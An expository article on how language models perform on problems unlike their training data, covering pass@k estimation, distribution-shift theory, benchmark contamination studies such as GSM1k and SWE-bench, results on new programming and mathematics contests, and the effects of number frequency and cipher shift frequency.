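# Language-model success rates on problems unlike their training data

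## What it means for a problem to be far from the training data

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, after training on a very large body of existing text. Such models now answer questions, write software and prove theorems, but a model that solves nearly every problem of a common type may fail on many problems of a type with few similar examples in its training data. Researchers measure this gap to help determine whether models generalise, meaning that they succeed on problems that were not in their training data, or mostly recombine methods and fragments that were. How large the gap looks depends on which meaning of "far from the training data" is used, since a problem can be far in one sense and close in another.

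### Training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Pretraining runs over trillions of tokens and gives the model most of its knowledge. Developers seldom publish the details, but the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models whose training data anyone can download. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen text that emphasized reasoning, coding and long documents. About 10 trillion tokens of the project's pretraining text were synthetic, meaning that software generated them for the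 purpose.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally sets out the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes requiring the model to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule can check it. For code, the checker can run tests. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged them, and looked for remaining weaknesses. One was in handling unfamiliar formats of harness, the software around a model that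 gives it tools, memory and feedback. The team then targeted such weaknesses with a last round of training on demonstrations.

Training data includes synthetic text, practice problems and demonstrations as well as text from the public web. A type of problem that is rare on the web may therefore be common among the practice problems. No new data is added after a date called the training cutoff.

### Success rates

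A success rate is the share of problems that a model solves under a stated protocol, which specifies the number of attempts, the tools, the feedback and the budget. Because the number of attempts matters so much, it is included in the notation pass@k, which means the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three example programming problems that Codex, an early OpenAI model, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. If p is the probability of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten attempts, the chances of solving the three problems are therefore almost 100%, 84% and 5%. The same model's expected success rate across the three problems rises from 36% with one attempt at each to 63% with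 ten and 80% with a hundred.

In practice p is unknown. Chen and colleagues draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right and we want to estimate pass@3. Of the 120 possible sets of three attempts, 56 contain no correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula would give 49%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate also needs independent attempts and an n that is large relative to k.

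Codex solved 28.8% of all 164 problems in that 2021 test with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred. Coding tests have become much harder since then, but success rates have still risen. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that they rose from 40% to more than 80% within a year on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix reported bugs in real software projects.

Which of two models does better can change as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. Yue and colleagues found that models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt, but that the versions from before reinforcement learning overtook them when both had many. On one mathematics benchmark, the earlier version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions easier to reach without adding new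 ones. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, because among 25 hard school-mathematics problems that the earlier version solved at least occasionally, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning.

That conclusion may hold only for problems close to the training data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning did widen the set of solvable problems on synthetic logic puzzles, which are probably scarcer in pretraining text than mathematics or code. It also warns that pass@k depends on the settings that control how varied the model's attempts are. For agents (models that work in a loop with tools), *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that on one category of task, the trained agent was slightly behind on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but 4 points ahead at k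 = 64.

Users who need a dependable tool care about the chance that all k attempts succeed, rather than the chance that at least one does. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets three in a row right only 42% of the time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, with two different harnesses. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. Single-run scores for an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap on another coding benchmark between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. A 3-point difference between familiar and unfamiliar problems, measured once, is therefore hardly evidence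 of a real difference. In Anthropic's experience with leading models, a success rate of zero over a hundred attempts most often means that the task is broken, so testers who build exotic problems have particular reason to check for this.

### Distribution shift

A problem x has probability p_train(x) of appearing in the training data and p_test(x) of appearing in the test or in use. Distribution shift means that p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x) for at least some problems. This definition compares whole distributions and does not measure how far a single problem is from the training data. A low p_train(x) does not measure that distance either, because almost any long, specific problem has a tiny probability under p_train, even one that differs from a textbook exercise only in its numbers.

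The correct answer to a problem can also change. If x is a problem and y is its answer, the probability of the two together is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), and either factor can change. When only p(x) changes, the model gets different questions, but the correct answer to each question stays the same. When p(y | x) changes, the same question has a new correct answer. For example, a country may have a new prime minister, or a software update may swap the order of a function's arguments. Knowing the old data better does not help with this second kind of change and may hurt.

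For language models, a change in the inputs is hard to separate from a change in the rule that determines the right answer, because the input usually includes the instructions. "Sort these numbers, treating larger as smaller" is a different input from "Sort these numbers", so a rule change stated in the prompt counts as a change in the input distribution, p(x). Only an unstated rule change alters the right answer to a fixed input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, also counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution, because familiar text can come with unfamiliar goals or tools. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) adds that part of a shift may lie in unobserved variables, which standard corrections don't address.

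A shift in the mix of familiar and unfamiliar problems can greatly change a model's success rate, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model solves 95% of familiar problems and 30% of unfamiliar ones. On a test where 90% of the problems are familiar, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. On a test where only 40% are familiar, it scores 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 30% = 56%. A test made up mostly of familiar problems can also hide progress on unfamiliar ones. If a new version solves 60% of unfamiliar problems and still solves 95% of familiar ones, its score rises by only 3 points on the first test, to 91.5%, but by 18 points on the second, to 74%.

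Learning theory offers a limit on how much worse things can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and not spam. It learns on a source domain S and then works on a target domain T, where a domain is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, their bound is

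ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the target error, the share of mistakes in the new domain. The first term on the right is the source error, the share of mistakes in the old domain.

The middle term measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that matter to the classifiers under consideration. Any two of those classifiers disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½ d(S, T). It is zero when the two input distributions are the same and can be as high as 1. In practice, it can be approximated by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse that classifier does, the closer the domains are.

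The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor, the single classifier with the lowest combined error on both domains. If the two domains label the same inputs in contradictory ways, no classifier can do well on both, so λ is large and a low source error doesn't guarantee a low target error. With a source error of 5%, a divergence term of 0.20 and a λ of 0.04, the target error is at most 29% and may be far lower.

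None of this yields a usable number for a commercial language model. Estimating the divergence requires samples from both domains, and the training data are secret. The K2 Team's open corpus solves that problem, but others remain. The theorem concerns two-way classification, whereas a language model writes long answers, many of which may be correct. The correction for finite samples grows with the flexibility of the class of classifiers, and for networks with hundreds of billions of parameters it would far exceed the other terms. A class that flexible also contains pairs of classifiers that disagree almost only on the target inputs, which pushes the divergence term towards 1, where the bound permits any error rate. Calculating λ requires correct labels from both domains and a best predictor that nobody can find. The bound's structure still applies, in that performance on a new domain depends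 on how well the model did on its training domain, how different the inputs are, and whether one rule can work for both.

### Five kinds of novelty

No single number for distance is available, so it helps to ask what is new about a problem. For example, sorting a list of numbers into increasing order is one of the most familiar tasks in computing, but it can become unfamiliar in at least five ways.

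| Kind of novelty | The sorting task, altered | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen instance | Sort 47, 3, 812, 59, 6, a list absent from the training data | Everything except the particular numbers |
| Rare form | Sort the same numbers by their last digit | The numbers and the general method |
| Unfamiliar language or interface | Write the sorting program in a language with very few public programs, or sort with a tool that only swaps neighbours | The goal and the logic |
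| New combination or greater length | Convert prices from three currencies, sort them and remove duplicates, or sort 5,000 numbers without running code | Each separate step |
| Unknown rules | Sort invented symbols whose order nobody states, learning it from which attempts succeed | The idea that some order exists |

Unseen instances are the weakest kind of distance from the training data, and they are common. There are 10^15 ordered lists of five numbers between 1 and 1,000. A corpus of 22 trillion tokens, the size the K2 Team used for several of its models, could hold less than half a percent of them even if it contained nothing else. A model that reliably sorts such lists therefore cannot be looking each one up. But its success may still depend on that form of problem being common in the training data, and such success is not evidence about the kinds of distance in the other four rows.

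A very slight change can make a problem's form rare. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a task about price tags in which replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered accuracy. The symbol has no bearing on the answer, so a systematic solution should not depend on it. The harness formats that caused problems for the K2 Team's merged model are a real example of the third kind. The model may be able to do the task, but the format through which it must act is new.

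The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Sorting by last digit is a rare form if it is treated as a variety of sorting, but a new combination if it is treated as taking the last digit and then sorting. Which description fits depends on what the model learned as a unit, and we can't tell that from the wording of the problem. The kinds also overlap, since a list of 5,000 numbers is an unseen instance too. The fifth kind differs most from the others because the prompt does not contain enough information to determine the answer, and the model has to gather the rest by acting.

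Small experiments make it easiest to be certain that something is new to a model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly unfamiliar data are hard to define for models with enormous pretraining corpora. It therefore starts with a toy setting, a model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and inserts a controlled number of typos. For the models people actually use, researchers nearly always have to infer that something is new.

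### Novelty and difficulty

Unfamiliar problems may also be harder, so a lower success rate on them could be due to unfamiliarity or difficulty. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items equivalent in content to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Easier problems were more likely to have an equivalent, so comparing success on problems with and without one would partly be comparing easy problems with hard ones.

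Researchers have three main ways to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. The most direct is to pose the same problem in two forms, one common and one rare, as with the currency signs. The logic stays the same, so a drop in success on the rare form points to unfamiliarity. This works only if the rare form is no harder than the common one. Sorting by last digit adds a step, and a program in an obscure language may need more lines than the same program in Python, so these changes can also make the problem harder.

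Human baselines help to check whether an unfamiliar form of a problem is harder in itself than the familiar one. If people find both forms equally easy and a model does not, the extra difficulty is specific to the model. But people also struggle with unfamiliar material. A professional programmer will have trouble with a language they have never seen, so comparing a model with that programmer is little help in judging how hard the problem itself is. Human baselines are most informative when the people tested are as new to the material as the model is.

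The third control is statistical. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) used regression to relate a model's results on each problem to the contest site's difficulty rating and to how often the problem appears on GitHub, the main public host of code. The regression allowed both relationships to differ between problems published before and after the training cutoff. If problems that appear often on GitHub are simply easier, models should do better on them in both periods. If models do better on them because they were trained on the solutions, the advantage should disappear after the cutoff. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but its design can be used for any model with a known cutoff.

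A regression that controls for difficulty needs a good measure of it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how difficult questions are from which test-takers answer them correctly. Here the test-takers are language models. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test problems grew, whether the test problems were harder or easier. A gap in difficulty is therefore a kind of distance from the training data. However, if models fail on unfamiliar problems, a difficulty score based on their answers will rate those problems as hard, and a regression that controls for the score will remove the effect it was meant to isolate.

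Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, separate distance from difficulty by holding the test fixed and varying the training data. They trained small models of 411 million parameters, each on web text from a single year, and tested each on text from every year. From each model's prediction error on a given year, they subtracted the error of the model trained on that year, which cancels the difficulty of the text. The remaining error grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. This is about the cleanest evidence available on distance, but it concerns how well small models predict text, not how well large models solve problems. Repeating the experiment with a leading model would be too expensive because it would require retraining the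 model a dozen times.

### Stand-ins for distance

Studies of large models therefore use quantities that are easier to measure and should track distance from the training data, though each is unreliable for a different reason.

Text overlap is the oldest measure of how far a problem is from the training data. It counts runs of identical words or characters that a test problem shares with the training data, and developers use it to screen for contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in that data. It misses almost all rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published screening methods to pairs of training and test items with the same content in different words, and no single method caught more than about 6.5% of them. Text overlap can also flag unrelated text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for exact matches in internet-sized corpora, describes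 documents that share wording with a test question but have nothing to do with it.

Term counts record how often a problem's ingredients, such as a particular number, name or operation, occur in a corpus. They are easy to compute but require an open corpus. A problem can also be unfamiliar even if its terms are frequent. For example, "last digit" and "sort" are both common, but their counts do not show how many worked examples of sorting by last digit a model was trained on.

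Repository counts, such as the number of GitHub projects in a given programming language, use public code as a proxy for the secret training corpus. For single problems, Roberts and colleagues counted mentions of a problem's name or identifier rather than solutions. They collected the counts in 2023 for models with a September 2021 cutoff, so some of what they counted did not exist when the models were trained. Synthetic text further weakens the link between public counts and training data, because a developer can generate any number of examples of something that hardly exists in public.

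Publication date is an imperfect measure of how far a problem is from the training data. A problem published after the cutoff should be absent from that data, but cutoffs are not always strict, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had trained on a small amount of later material. A more serious limitation is that a recent problem may not be a new kind of problem. When Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 by year, success fell over time on a task about scientific citations and rose over time on questions about news articles. Differences between users also sometimes matter more than differences in date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares small models trained on one set of users' requests with models trained on the same kind of requests as the test. The mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the sets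 differed in time. When they differed in user group or region, it lost about 88% and won almost none.

Embedding similarity comes closest to comparing meanings. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the angle between two embeddings indicates how alike the texts are. But two problems can share a topic and vocabulary and still need different solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1) were true equivalents. About 76% of Codeforces problems had an equivalent among their hundred closest matches in a training dataset, but the closest match was an equivalent for only 28%. Further training on close neighbours that were not equivalents brought no clear gain on three benchmarks, and on one, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%.

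## Problems the model has already seen

Contamination raises a score when a model recalls an answer it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can work out 40% of the problems on a test, and a quarter of the problems appear with their solutions in its training data. If it gets 90% of that quarter and 40% of the rest right, its score is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40% = 52.5%. The extra 12.5 points come from memorisation, but someone who sees only the score cannot tell.

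Contamination is hard to prevent. Benchmark makers sometimes add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers recognise the test files and leave them out of training. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, the full account of Roberts, Thakur and colleagues' regression study, gives the example of BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks. Every BIG-bench file contained such a string, but GPT-4's training data still included the benchmark.

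### The training cutoff as a natural experiment

The training cutoff gives outsiders a natural experiment. If problems published before and after the cutoff are otherwise alike, the difference in a model's success rates on them estimates the effect of having trained on the older ones.

In an early and much-cited comparison, Horace He tweeted in March 2023 that GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Luck is a poor explanation, because if ten successes fell at random among twenty problems, the chance that all ten would be in the older group is 1 in 184,756. But we can't tell from these twenty results whether the newer problems were harder.

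Roberts and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They used problems published from 2010 to 2023 on Codeforces and from 2001 to 2023 on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. Both sets include problems from before and after September 2021, the training-data cutoff for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. On Codeforces, the models wrote programs, and the researchers measured the share of test cases each program passed. On Project Euler, the models had to give the number directly.

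In its simplest form, the regression is

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + bD + cG + P(a′ + b′D + c′G)

Here q is the chance of passing a test case, D is the site's difficulty rating and G is the logarithm of the number of times public GitHub projects mention the problem. P is 0 for problems before the cutoff and 1 for later ones. The effect of GitHub presence is therefore c before the cutoff and c + c′ after it. Memorisation would make c positive and c + c′ about zero.

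| Model and site | Change in the odds of passing per unit of G, before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | +4.5% | No effect |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | +2.5% | Slightly positive, weak evidence |
| Code Bison (Google), Codeforces | +3.1% | No clear effect, very uncertain |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | +47.8% | None of 73 problems solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | +27.7% | None of 73 problems solved |

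If the logarithm is natural, a hundredfold increase in mentions raises G by 4.6. That would raise GPT-4's chance of passing a Codeforces test case from, for example, 50% to 55%, and its chance of answering a Project Euler problem correctly from 10% to about 40%. Memorisation would explain the difference, because a Project Euler answer is a single number, which is much easier to memorise than the working program that Codeforces requires.

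The evidence is weaker for the other models than for GPT-4, the only one whose confidence intervals before and after the cutoff did not overlap. Code Bison had a later cutoff, in February 2023, which left few new problems to test it on. Roberts and colleagues collected the Codeforces counts in July 2023, when the newer problems had been public for less than two years, so their counts probably varied less, which makes any association harder to detect. Two other checks for memorisation did not fit the pattern. The models were no better at recalling the titles of widely copied problems, and they were worse at recalling their topic tags.

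### Are later problems harder?

One objection to cutoff studies is that later problems may be harder. The regression addresses this by holding the difficulty rating fixed, and Roberts and colleagues also found no significant change in the mix of topics and difficulty ratings after the cutoff. But the ratings may miss some of the difficulty. The median length of a Codeforces test input rose after the cutoff from 18 to 38 characters for public test cases and from 21 to 27 for private ones. The researchers treat longer inputs as a rough sign of harder cases, so their data give the objection some support.

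A general rise in difficulty could explain lower success on later problems, but not why a problem's presence on GitHub stopped predicting success. The Codeforces regression is therefore better evidence of contamination than the drop in success alone. Rising difficulty is harder to rule out on Project Euler, because a model that solves nothing after the cutoff leaves no variation in success for the regression to analyze.

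*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) provides another check by comparing programming languages. In Java, GPT-4o's success rate with one attempt fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its training cutoff to 32.8% on later tasks. In Scala, it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code, it stayed low and stable. If the later tasks were just harder, success should have fallen in those languages too, although low scores have less room to fall.

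LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, regularly collects new problems from contest sites and records their release dates, so that testers can score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff. To compare two models, testers use problems released after the later of the two cutoffs. If one model's training data end in January and the other's in June, only problems from July onwards count. Excluding the older problems makes the test smaller. With 50 problems and a success rate of about 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The benchmark also needs a continuing supply of new problems, because the current ones may end up in the training data of later models.

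### A newly written twin of an old test

Another way to get unseen problems is to write new ones. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school-mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 problems that human writers produced without any help from language models. The researchers kept GSM1k private during the study.

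Zhang and colleagues tried to make GSM1k as difficult as GSM8k by matching the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When people were shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, they picked the odd one out 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In a separate test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before GSM8k was published, also did about equally well on both.

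Even so, some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed it to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no gap. The models with gaps had not simply memorised the test. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

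Contamination explains only part of these gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8k. Conversely, the Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their developers found a few GSM8k problems in the training data.

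The leading models may show no gap because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems even without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. If they are right, contamination matters less as a test becomes easier for a model, since recall doesn't help with problems it can already solve. Top models had passed 95% on GSM8k by June 2024, so the test is now too easy to be informative. The nearest equivalent for current models is olympiad mathematics.

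### Software repair and remembered fixes

SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark on which success rates rose quickly, has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task begins with a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests that it cannot see. The projects and the original fixes are public, so they are likely to be in training data.

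In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs of memorisation by giving ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, without the code, and asking for the path of a file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% accuracy. The table shows o3's results from the paper's charts, with a separate column for issues that did not contain file paths or import statements, which could reveal the answer.

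| Source of the issues | o3, all issues | o3, issues without such clues |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| More recent issues from SWE-bench projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

Much of this success may not require memory of a particular task. A model that has learned a project's layout can often guess which file is at fault, as can a programmer who knows the project well. The gap between the first two rows may also be due to task selection rather than memory, because experts chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions. The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because neither set of tasks was selected this way. Between them, o3's score drops by 10 points on all issues and by 13 on those without clues.

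The paper is inconsistent about the more recent issues. The ten models' scores range from 50% to 68% in the text, but from 43% to 59% in the chart. The best score fell by 3 points between the older and newer issues if the text is right, or by 12 if the chart is. The highest score on the other projects also differs, at 53% in the text and 56% in the chart. Both sets of figures show a large gap between SWE-bench Verified and the other projects, though differences between the projects could account for some of it.

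A more direct test gave eight models the lines of code just before each fix, without the issue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one part of the original fix word for word in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some fixes are short enough to guess, so not every match shows memorisation. These tests also don't measure how much contamination raises the benchmark score. In the real benchmark, a model can search the code for the faulty file instead of remembering it.

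*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company examined 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

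These flaws give contaminated models a larger advantage. To pass one task from Django, a web framework, a model had to add the parameter `edit_only`, which the description did not require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was probably added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. A programmer without that knowledge could fix the problem and still fail the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If memorisation explains all 31, which OpenAI does not establish, it added about 6 points to the model's score. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%, slightly above the best score at the time.

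OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. All three could recall details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix and could have revealed it to the models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model recalled a task, so the extent of the memorisation remains unclear.

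OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Leading models' scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Memorised fixes can therefore raise scores on a public software benchmark, while faulty tests often lower them.

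### Contests written after training

New contests avoid most of these difficulties. The organisers write new problems, human contestants' results show how hard they are, and a model tested on the day of the contest cannot have trained on the solutions. If success on older problems had been mostly memorisation, models should have done badly on the new ones.

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system had the same five-hour limit as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. An OpenAI researcher cited by Willison (2025) said the system could run code but had no internet access. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its system solved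 10 problems, enough for second place among the university teams.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions, so the perfect score was not achieved entirely on first attempts. No human team solved that last problem. Twelve problems are also a small sample. A system with a 78% chance of solving each problem, independently, would get all 12 right about one time in twenty.

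The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, has six problems worth a total of 42 points. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, earned full marks in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did. The companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu states that it allowed no human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. An investor who gave the same problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, reported 42 points for each.

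These results followed rapid improvement. Google's 2024 system solved four of the six problems in two to three days. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025. The problems were new every year, so recall of their solutions cannot explain the improvement.

The contests therefore show that models can solve new and difficult problems, but these problems are of a very familiar kind. Each one states everything a solver needs, has an answer the organisers already know, and can be solved by a skilled person within hours. Models can train on large archives of past problems, and for programming contests an automatic judge can score any number of practice attempts. Even a new problem may closely resemble one in the training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for most of the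 Codeforces problems they examined.

Training on problems of the same kind makes a large difference. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes training two models on 22,000 programming problems. The training raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, from 130 to 291. A method that repeatedly tested and revised its solutions raised this to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. A system built on the larger model then attempted the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

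OpenAI has stressed that it did not train its systems specifically for each competition. The systems may still have practised heavily on contest problems in general, and OpenAI has not published its training data. A perfect contest score does not show how well a model would do on an altered problem in an unusual form, a company's private code, or research mathematics, where nobody may know whether a solution exists.

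## Rarer versions of familiar tasks

Contest problems are new instances of a common kind of problem. Researchers can also take a task with a well-known method and give it numbers, rules or wording that seldom appear in training data. Most disputes over these experiments are about whether the rare version is also harder.

### Common and uncommon numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether models are better at arithmetic with numbers that appear often in their training text. They used three models from EleutherAI, a research group that had also published the models' training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then asked the largest model, GPT-J-6B, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50.

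With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth, and more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right overall, and the gap between the most and least common tenths was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appear on the order of millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

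However, common numbers may also be easier to work with. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common and simple to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed other such factors. One of their results suggests that frequency matters less when the rule is very simple. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, and after eight examples GPT-J got 99.6% of these conversions right, with no gap between common and rare numbers. But a score that high leaves almost no room for a gap, a problem that recurs in tests of stronger models.

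### One procedure, 25 ciphers

Ciphers allow a better match in difficulty between the common and rare versions of a task. In a shift cipher, each letter moves forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet, going back to *a* after *z*. "Stay here" becomes "fgnl urer" with a shift of 13 and "uvca jgtg" with a shift of 2. To decode either message, you move each letter back by that message's shift.

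A shift cipher uses the same procedure for all 25 possible shifts, but people use some shifts far more than others. Forum members use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Tutorials often use a shift of 1, the simplest case, or 3, which Julius Caesar used. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, estimated from a large collection of web text that a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

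In another test, GPT-4 had to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts, where a shift is the number of places each letter moves along the alphabet. The prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts.

Difficulty can't explain this pattern. Larger shifts take more counting, so a shift of 2 should be easier than 3 and much easier than 13, yet GPT-4's accuracy with a shift of 2 was only 2%. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) chose shift ciphers for a later study, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, because the number of steps a shift requires isn't correlated with its frequency online. Frequency doesn't explain everything either, because 13 is by far the most common shift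 but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the mix of documents in GPT-4's training data may differ from their web sample. A tutorial may also teach a model more about decoding than a forum post with a hidden spoiler.

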